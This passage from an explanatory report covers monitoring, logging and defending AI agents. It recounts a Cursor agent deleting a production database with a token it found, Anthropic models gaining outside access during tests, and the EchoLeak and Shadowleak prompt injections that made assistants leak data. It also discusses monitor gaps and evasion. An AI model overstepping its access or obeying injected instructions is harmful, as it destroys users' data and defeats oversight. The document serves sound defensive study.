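There are about 111 false alarms for each true one (9,999 ÷ 90), so the chance that a flagged run is really bad is 90 ÷ 10,089, or 0.9%. Even a working monitor produces this result, because good runs outnumber bad ones so heavily that a small error rate among them creates far more alerts than the bad runs do. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 840 hours to check them all, and would probably check less carefully after the first hundred false alarms.

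A monitor that caught every bad run would barely help, because there would still be 100 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring the ratio down to 11. A second monitor could also check the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 81 bad runs and about 100 good ones would remain flagged, which a person could check in two days. However, 19 bad runs would escape instead of ten. Independence is also doubtful when both monitors are language models reading the same transcript.

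It may be better to look where bad runs are more common. Among runs in which the recruitment agent reads staff records and then emails an outsider, perhaps one in 100 is bad. At that rate, the original monitor would raise only 1.1 false alarms for each true one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had gained access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, largely from its own testing and training. The first stage searched for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed these and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, with no others as serious. Claude therefore had to review 2.3 million flagged transcripts per incident, although most were not strictly false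 alarms, since the first stage looked for internet access and not for wrongdoing.

An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents. Anthropic had used an agentic search to choose which transcripts to scan, and the search missed the set containing the fourth. The company discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. A better classifier would not have found the fourth incident, because its transcripts were not scanned. The 90% in the worked example likewise applies only to runs that the monitor receives.

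An alert also needs someone to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs for weeks before its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic also monitors the agents that work inside the company, where a failure could do more damage than at most customers. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after the event, from measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes and some classifiers. The report also assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act on aims their developer did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists,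 the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relating to chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists another disclosure, that agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them. Like the overlooked transcripts, these seem to be failures of coverage more than of accuracy.

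In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also judge the monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggests. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how much weaker it was.

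Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its monitoring without testing the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but METR states that there were no redactions and that its conclusions stayed the same. In response to Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of its methodology. Because the review deals with catastrophic risk, it gives no reason to doubt the figures on turn length or automatic approval, but it does make it harder to rely on a developer's own account of how well it monitors its agents.

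Anthropic does not appear to have answered the review directly. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It also said it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The October reviewers had started under the older terms and did not have this access.

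Under the new arrangement, the public has to trust what the evaluators report. In a December 4 letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in a different METR report, which covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. White refused to give the committee the unredacted text and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

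## The PocketOS database deletion: what a log must record

On Friday, April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. An investigator needs a record of the particular run to explain such an event, because a usage study could at best count it. The two detailed accounts come from PocketOS's founder and from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The founder publicly blamed Railway and contacted lawyers, so the points on which the accounts agree are probably reliable.

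### The deletion and the recovery

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane recounts that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for an API token, which a program uses in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then used curl, a program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single volumeDelete command with the ID of the volume that held the production data, on which the live service ran.

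Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which Railway neither confirms nor disputes in its account. The most recent backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports that the company recovered the data. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's chief executive had told Crane that this should not have been possible, although by Abdelwahab's account the API worked as Railway had designed it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

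It is less clear what happened to the backups. Crane believed they were deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. He does not say which copy the company used to recover the data. The common description, that the agent deleted the database and its backups, therefore matches what the customer could see, but the data survived somewhere.

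### Which credential the agent used

Crane and Abdelwahab both identify the credential as a Railway API token, and both print the same command, addressed to Railway's servers. Crane also attributes the loss of the backups to that command alone. A conflicting account in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) is almost certainly wrong. Smith writes that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, used it to reach the database, and then searched for the backups. The article draws on an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells software for managing such keys.

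The two men disagree about how much Railway let customers restrict a token. Crane claims that every Railway token gives unlimited access. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access: account tokens, which cover everything the account can reach; workspace tokens; project tokens, which a customer can confine to one environment; and OAuth, through which a user grants an outside application specific permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane was wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, but he was partly right, because workspace and project tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a token works and not what it can do there. A token confined to staging should have prevented this deletion, but a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

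### What the agent said afterwards

Neither side has published its logs, but we can roughly infer what they could establish. Railway received an authenticated request, so its records should include the token, command, volume and time. They probably would not show that an agent made the request, because the API treated it like one from a person's command line or an automated deployment script. Evidence of the agent's role has to come from the Cursor session at PocketOS, which should also contain the user's request, the file with the token and any approval.

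Crane relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote what he calls a confession. It said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model answers such a question by producing text that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion. The agent may have had some of its earlier reasoning to draw on, or it may have composed a plausible explanation after the fact.

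An investigator could check parts of the confession against a trace, which would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. Crane confirms that the rule the agent quoted is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. But the quoted wording forbids destructive git commands, which alter a project's code history, and the agent extended it to databases. No log could confirm that the agent "guessed". Abdelwahab also writes that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step. He presumably took this from Crane, since Railway's own records could not have shown it.

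### The entry an investigator would need

A log entry for the deletion should have nine fields. The two accounts fill them in only partly.

| Field | What the accounts establish | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | Cursor's version and full instructions |
| User | Someone at PocketOS | Who started the session |
| Task | Routine work in staging | The exact request |
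| Credential | Account-wide Railway token, created for managing domains | The token's ID and creation date |
| Tool and arguments | curl, with volumeDelete and a volume ID | How the agent obtained the volume ID |
| Rule applied | Written instruction against destructive git commands; no check at Railway's API | Whether Cursor's advertised guardrails examined the command |
| Approval | No request for a deletion and no confirmation step, according to Crane | Cursor's approval settings |
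| Result | Volume deleted, backups apparently gone, data later recovered | Railway's reply to the command |
| Time | Afternoon of April 24; nine seconds | Exact start and end, with time zone |

The credential field should contain an identifier for the token, never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use it. The field for rules needs an entry even when no rule applied, so that an investigator can tell a missing rule from a missing record. The result should come from the system that carried out the command, since an agent can misreport what it did. The log also needs entries for the steps that led to the deletion, including those that looked harmless at the time. Without a record of the agent opening the file with the token, nobody could explain how a job in staging reached the live database. For some systems, the EU AI Act sets how long an organisation must keep these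 records.

### An agent acting under a borrowed name

The deletion would appear in Railway's records under PocketOS's account, as if the company had ordered it. Similarly, if a recruitment agent found an HR manager's token for the staff database in a shared folder and used it to open absence records, the database log would show the manager opening them.

These are called bearer tokens because they work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, lists them among several old security problems that agents are bringing back. People lend agents their own credentials. Tokens stay valid for a long time and are stored unprotected in configuration files and logs, and many of them give far more access than the work requires. NIST warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets, and that even a tightly restricted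 agent may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access.

Like the six cyber agencies, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying it to the identity of whoever operates the agent. A log could then show that a particular coding agent deleted the volume on behalf of a particular employee. This would have helped PocketOS very little on the day, because an agent with its own identity can still use somebody else's token if it finds one. Short-lived tokens would have been more useful, since a token that lasted an hour would probably have expired before the agent opened the file. NIST also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a private key, so that a copied token is useless by itself. This works only if the key is not stored with the token.

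Railway now directs customers to its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, which leaves no token on the disk. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This claim is too strong, because PocketOS's agent got past Railway's existing safeguards by calling the API directly, and another agent could do the same if it found an old token.

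The US government had already asked about such problems in January, when NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments by March 9 on agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems. It covers attacks through the data a model reads or learns from, planted backdoors, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. The PocketOS deletion belongs to the last group. In the request, which imposes no duties, NIST asked how to detect incidents after deployment, whether monitoring raises legal or privacy difficulties, and how widely organisations use methods for undoing an agent's actions.

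Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, both told NIST that the federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm (Wallsten, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). At PocketOS nobody broke in and the token was valid, so a security team that looked only for intruders would have seen nothing unusual. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asked for durable logs that let an organisation reconstruct events and assign responsibility.

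In NIST's separate project on agent identity, Booth and colleagues asked how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny the link, and how to make agents log their actions and intent verifiably. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Intent will be harder to log than actions, because a stated intention is also text from the model and has the same weaknesses as the confession.

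### A common format for traces

An investigator of the PocketOS deletion has to piece together evidence from systems that belong to different companies. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, offers a shared format. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trace consists of spans, each of which records one unit of work and its place in the run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. At PocketOS, one span would have covered the agent's whole run, with smaller spans under it for opening the file and running curl.

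OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page lists attributes for an agent's ID, name and description. The application supplies the name and description, so these are labels that do not prove anything to an outside system. A trace could correctly record the agent as Cursor even though the token Cursor presented to Railway identified only PocketOS's account.

Spans from two companies are linked automatically only if the request between them carries the trace's identifier. The conventions provide for this in MCP calls, according to the vendor TrueFoundry, but a plain curl command carries no trace identifier unless somebody adds it. Even with full tracing on both sides, an investigator would probably have had to match Railway's record to the agent's by time and volume ID.

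The conventions are also still changing often, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added MCP, and 1.41 introduced a requirement to name the tool in its span. As of May there was no public date for a stable version. A company that adopts the conventions now should record which version it used, or its older traces may become hard to interpret.

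Naik and colleagues stress that observing a system is different from governing it. A perfect trace would not have slowed the deletion, and blocking a step before it happens requires a separate mechanism. Their own product, Traccia, adds hashes to traces so that later changes to them can be detected.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also depends on the hash before it:

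h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

A toy version shows how this works. Each entry has a code number, H(a, b) is the last two digits of 7a + 3b, and the starting value is h(0) = 0.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens the file with the token | 12 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 |
| 2. Agent sends volumeDelete | 45 | 7 × 36 + 3 × 45 = 387 | 87 |
| 3. Railway reports success | 30 | 7 × 87 + 3 × 30 = 699 | 99 |

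Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "Agent lists volumes", with code 46. Its hash should now be 90 (7 × 36 + 3 × 46 = 390), but the log still has 87, so the edit is detectable. A more careful forger would also recalculate the hashes from that entry onwards, which gives 90 and then 20. The log would then be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 99, could detect the change. An organisation therefore has to store that hash somewhere the forger cannot reach, for example with an auditor.

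The toy function is easy to cheat, because an entry with code 145 would also produce 87. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same hash.

Now suppose the logger never recorded the second entry. The chain begins with 36 as before, and "Railway reports success" then gives 42 (7 × 36 + 3 × 30 = 342). This two-entry log passes every check, and the auditor who receives 42 as its final hash has no reason to doubt it, because a hash chain protects only the entries that were recorded.

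*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) addresses this gap with a separate assumption, trace completeness, which requires the recorder to seal an entry for every lasting change before the change takes effect. The paper meets this requirement by giving only one component the credentials for making changes, so that the agent has to go through that component and leave a record. At PocketOS, by contrast, a working token lay in a file that the agent could read, so the agent could have reached Railway without passing any recorder.

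In their scheme, each event contains the previous event's hash, a signature, the permission under which the agent acted, and a reference to the decision that allowed the step. Their preliminary prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run, and a standard trace of eight events used about 1.1 kilobytes. Both researchers work for the company AlphaBitCore, but if these figures are even roughly right, processing time and storage are poor reasons not to keep such a log.

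A second log, kept by another company, also helps to find missing entries. If Railway's log included a deletion that PocketOS's log did not, PocketOS's log would be incomplete. This check works only if Railway keeps its log independently and is willing to share it.

### When an intact record is still insufficient

A log can be complete in format and still leave the important questions unanswered. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests what happens when a reviewer assumes that a record is sufficient because it exists. The benchmark uses eight questions about a decision: who acted, on whose authority, what the agent requested and carried out, which rule applied, what the decision was based on, which data and resources it touched, which versions were in force, and how strong the verification is. The nine fields in the PocketOS table cover most of this, but an investigator would also need the surrounding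 trace for the basis of the decision and something like a hash chain for the verification.

Solozobov generated 64 synthetic cases by combining eight kinds of record, such as signed delegation chains and firewall logs, with eight conditions. The record is complete under only one condition, so eight of the 64 records are sufficient. In the rest, something is missing or contradictory, such as the rule that applied or the identity of the actor. Solozobov then used five simple rules to decide which records to accept.

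| Rule for accepting a record | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share of all 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains a trace | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| It has a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| It contains a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| It contains all of four standard kinds of document | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| It passes the validator for its kind of record | 8 | 0 | 0% |

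The first three rules accepted every record that lacked the chain of authority or the applicable rule, or contained conflicting identities. Railway's record of the deletion would probably lack the chain of authority, since it would show a valid token and a successful command but not whether anyone at PocketOS had authorised the agent to use them.

These percentages do not measure how often real logs fall short, because Solozobov made seven out of eight cases deficient. A rule that accepted everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of them, and a rule that accepts any trace fails whenever the trace survives but something else is missing. The answer key also comes from the same rules that generated the cases, with no human judges. The two stricter rules accepted and rejected records as accurately as Solozobov's own scorer, which is supposed to also identify what is missing. The scorer classified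 only 56% of the individual properties correctly, and only 25% for the question of what the agent requested and carried out. The eight questions, used as a checklist for deciding what to log, are therefore more useful than the scores.

### Whether the case is typical

Other coding agents had destroyed data before. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files and stopped running processes after the user had told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. Crane also writes that another user lost a dissertation and an operating system after asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. Solozobov took the idea for the benchmark from a report, also from December 2025, that the coding tool Antigravity had wiped a user's D drive. In all of these cases the agent went well beyond its task, as it did at PocketOS, but as far as the short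 descriptions show, none involved a credential that the agent had found for itself.

Smith describes a closer match on that point. An agent told to create a sample database for testing found an SSH key (a credential for logging in to remote computers), used it to enter a server, and copied real personal data into a database that the whole team could see. Nothing was deleted. The story comes from AppViewX's chief executive, in the same article as the mistaken AWS key, and names neither the company nor the date, so an investigator could follow it up, but it is not yet evidence.

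Nobody has a reliable rate for such incidents. Crane compiled his list while making a case against two companies. AppViewX's figure of 144 machine identities for every human one, up from 92 two years earlier, covers accounts and credentials rather than accidents. Anthropic's count of irreversible tool calls did not separate deletions users wanted from those they did not. People are much more likely to write about a lost company database than about an agent that stopped in time.

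The conditions behind the PocketOS deletion seem ordinary. NIST describes keeping overly broad, long-lived tokens in readable files as a common practice. It was probably unusual for such a token, a live database and an API that deleted without delay to come together in one run. Railway now delays deletion, which gives its customers 48 hours to undo the damage, but an agent may find a similar token for a provider that has no such delay.

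## The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak: tracing data through an agent

A data leak is harder to reconstruct than the single destructive command in the PocketOS case, because each step may be ordinary reading or writing, and an investigator has to follow the information from one step to the next. The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, chats and files. It is the only known vulnerability listed in the AI Agent Index's entry for Copilot Agents.

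### An outsider's email and an employee's question

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from the published work of Aim Labs, the research team that found it. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence but contains instructions meant for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material, retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents, and follows the instructions in the email. Its answer then carries internal data to an address the outsider controls, without the employee clicking on anything. The outsider never logs in, and Copilot reads only material that the employee could already open.

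Aim Labs built a working demonstration of the leak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on June 11. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, but this is the company's own account, and a victim would have noticed at most something like a broken image.

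Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. This is a little strong, since the only known theft was the researchers' demonstration. Simon Willison also points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that a dozen other products had suffered similar attacks, in which the user had to click a link; EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click.

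### Why a list of permitted databases would have looked fine

An auditor who checked Copilot's access at one of the affected companies in early 2025 would have approved every permission. Copilot could read an employee's mailbox, which it needed for summarising emails, and any file the employee could read. It could answer the employee, whose software could load content from Microsoft's own services. The fault lay in the combination of these permissions, which let an outsider's text control what Copilot did with internal files. The data then left the company through a Microsoft service on the list of permitted addresses.

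TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Aim Labs made the same point, objecting that an email from someone without privileges should not be able to relate to privileged data at all. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The "rule of 2" in Spain's data protection guidance addresses the same combination.

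Prompt injection is therefore a problem of data flow as well as wording. Microsoft already had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, and the email got past it. A data-flow check depends on where the text came from, what else is in the prompt and where the output is going, not on how the text is worded.

A stricter list would not have helped much. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a web page, which is usually harmless unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed list must either permit the site, which is insecure, or block it, which is too restrictive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same argument about email. If an agent is allowed to send messages, an injected instruction can make it put sensitive data into a plausible message. The recruitment agent has to send email because it invites people to interviews.

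The employer's own records may not show the leak either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Shadowleak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research when connected to Gmail and the web. A crafted email could lead the agent to search the inbox and send what it found to an outside site. The data left from the provider's servers, so the transfer could be missing from the logs of the user's browser and company network. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August.

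### How information-flow labels work

Another approach is to attach the restrictions to the data. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and it goes back at least to a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes its use in agents in three steps.

1. **Label.** Each item that the agent reads gets a confidentiality label, which states who may see it, and a trust label, which states whether an outsider could have written or altered it. (The technical literature calls the second one integrity.)
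2. **Propagate.** Anything the agent derives from several items inherits the strictest label of each kind. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and one personal input makes it personal.
3. **Check.** Before each tool call, a separate program compares the labels with the rule for that tool and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The model has no part in this decision, so an email cannot talk its way past the check.

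In the simplest version, the labels apply to the whole prompt, because nobody can reliably tell which part of it influenced the model's output. Suppose the recruitment agent reads an email from an outsider and then a staff file. The email counts as public because it contains none of the employer's secrets.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the prompt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter makes a request | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
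| Agent opens the outsider's email | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted |
| Agent opens the staff file | Personal, trusted | Personal, untrusted |
| Agent tries to send an email outside | | Refused |

Under this rule, the agent may send personal data out only if its prompt is trusted. If it had read only the outsider's email, it could have replied, because it had no personal data to reveal. It could also have sent the data out if it had read only the staff file, because no outsider's text could have influenced that decision, assuming the recruiter wanted the data sent. A more cautious employer could require in every case that the recipient be allowed to read the data, which would also catch some of the model's own mistakes.

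Real systems often replace "personal" with a list of permitted readers. If t is the trust label and R the set of readers, two items combine as follows:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t is "trusted" only if both t₁ and t₂ are. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Under the rule above, the agent may send the summary if t is "trusted" or if every recipient belongs to R₁ ∩ R₂.

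Microsoft gives an example without any attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not authorised to see them. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco on its own.

Labels would have stopped part of what the recruitment agent did on Tuesday. The CVs were untrusted because applicants had written them, and the absence record was personal, so labels would have stopped the agent from mentioning the sick leave to an outside consultant. But the agent could still have ranked the applicant lower because of the leave, since the ranking stayed inside the company. These labels specify who may see a record but not what it may be used for, which is central to an employer's duties under the GDPR.

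It is less certain that labels would have stopped EchoLeak. They would have marked Copilot's prompt as confidential and untrusted, which should have blocked any attempt to send data out. But the data left through an answer to the employee. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats answers to the user as harmless in its standard design and checks only tool calls, though it notes that a developer can check answers as well. Microsoft's later account suggests treating links in an answer as public channels unless they lead to an approved host, but EchoLeak used an approved host. A label system would have caught the leak only if its designers had realised that displaying an answer could send data out.

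### CaMeL and FIDES

Under the simple scheme, an agent can do very little after it reads one untrusted email. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Both build on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the planning model has access to tools and a second model, which has none, reads the untrusted text. The second model's output goes into a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading its contents.

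Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed CaMeL to close a gap in this design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Under the earlier design, someone who can tamper with the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address with another. In CaMeL, the planning model turns the request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and records which sources each variable came from and who may read it. Bob's address is untrusted because it came from the notes. Unless the user's rules already list it as a known address, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

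FIDES, from Microsoft, plans one step at a time. Its planning model receives the result of each tool call, except for any part that would make the prompt's label stricter, which FIDES stores in a variable. The planner can open the variable and accept the stricter label, or have a second model answer a question about it in a fixed format. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails asks for a meeting. The second model answers only yes or no, which lets the planner continue but cannot carry an injected instruction, although an outsider could still fake a meeting request. The version the researchers tested did not include this feature, because few of the test tasks needed it.

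Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can stop protected data from flowing directly into a forbidden call, but the proof does not cover what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. For example, an applicant who receives no invitation learns something about the ranking, regardless of how the data is labelled.

### Tasks completed with and without protection

The main benchmark for both systems is AgentDojo, which simulates office software, travel booking, a bank and the chat service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and testers can hide attacks in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack. The averages weight the four areas equally.

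| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Under attack, the ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks switched off and none with them on, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. Hiding text from the planner thus prevented most of the attacks, and the checks prevented the rest. This protection reduced the share of tasks completed by about 34 percentage points.

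The result of zero depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An employer has no such list of future attacks, so the test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often the labels would be right in practice. The loss of only 6.3% in the paper's summary comes from a stronger model, o1, with the checks off. It measures the effect of hiding text, and the loss is larger with the checks on.

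The share of tasks an agent completes with CaMeL varies greatly between tests. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives the original result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of the released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The rerun used an adapted set-up as a comparison for the paper's own system, which completed 59. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also presents its own system, likewise found that CaMeL blocked the most attacks (99.3%) but completed fewer tasks and ran more slowly. CaMeL's security holds up well across these tests, even when competitors run them, but the original loss of seven percentage points is not a safe planning assumption.

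CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with teams of agents on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Task completion fell by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Newer models also resist more attacks without CaMeL. In an extended version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attack attempts on its own. The researchers warn against relying on this, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in a large outside test. Willison considers even a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, since an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

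Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect because, unlike a call to an email tool, a mouse click has no fixed meaning. It may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a complete plan before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever it might find there. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers could not add steps, but a fake cookie notice could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its plan.

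Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to label systems, because the protected agent works without help, while a company would probably make an unprotected one ask permission before each consequential action. They therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without any approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask permission finished 24.3% of tasks this way, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, which takes the rules into account when planning, reached 59.1%. By this measure, labels allow an agent to do more. The argument is sound for an employer who would otherwise insist on approvals, but Anthropic's usage data suggest that many experienced users would not insist on them.

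### Labels spread, and people have to assign them

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that FIDES is available to developers as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. The announcement does not extend it to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The software records labels and decisions for each call. These records could show an auditor that an outsider's email and a personal file were in the same prompt, but not which sentence of the file ended up in the answer.

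Microsoft concedes that the labels can be too cautious. Once an untrusted item enters the prompt, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the item. The labels can also require approval for a legitimate action, such as the recruitment agent's invitation to an internal applicant on Monday. If each CV is readable only by the recruiter and its author, then once the agent has read two applicants' CVs, only the recruiter may read what it writes, and the invitation needs approval. The agent can avoid some of these approvals by drafting each invitation from one applicant's file, but it needs all the files to rank the applicants.

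Frequent requests make approval less useful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Prudentia reduces the number of requests by letting a person vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the person makes one decision instead of ten. In the tests, however, the researchers assumed that the person would decide correctly. A recruiter who vouched for a CV without noticing instructions hidden in white text at the bottom would approve every action based on those instructions.

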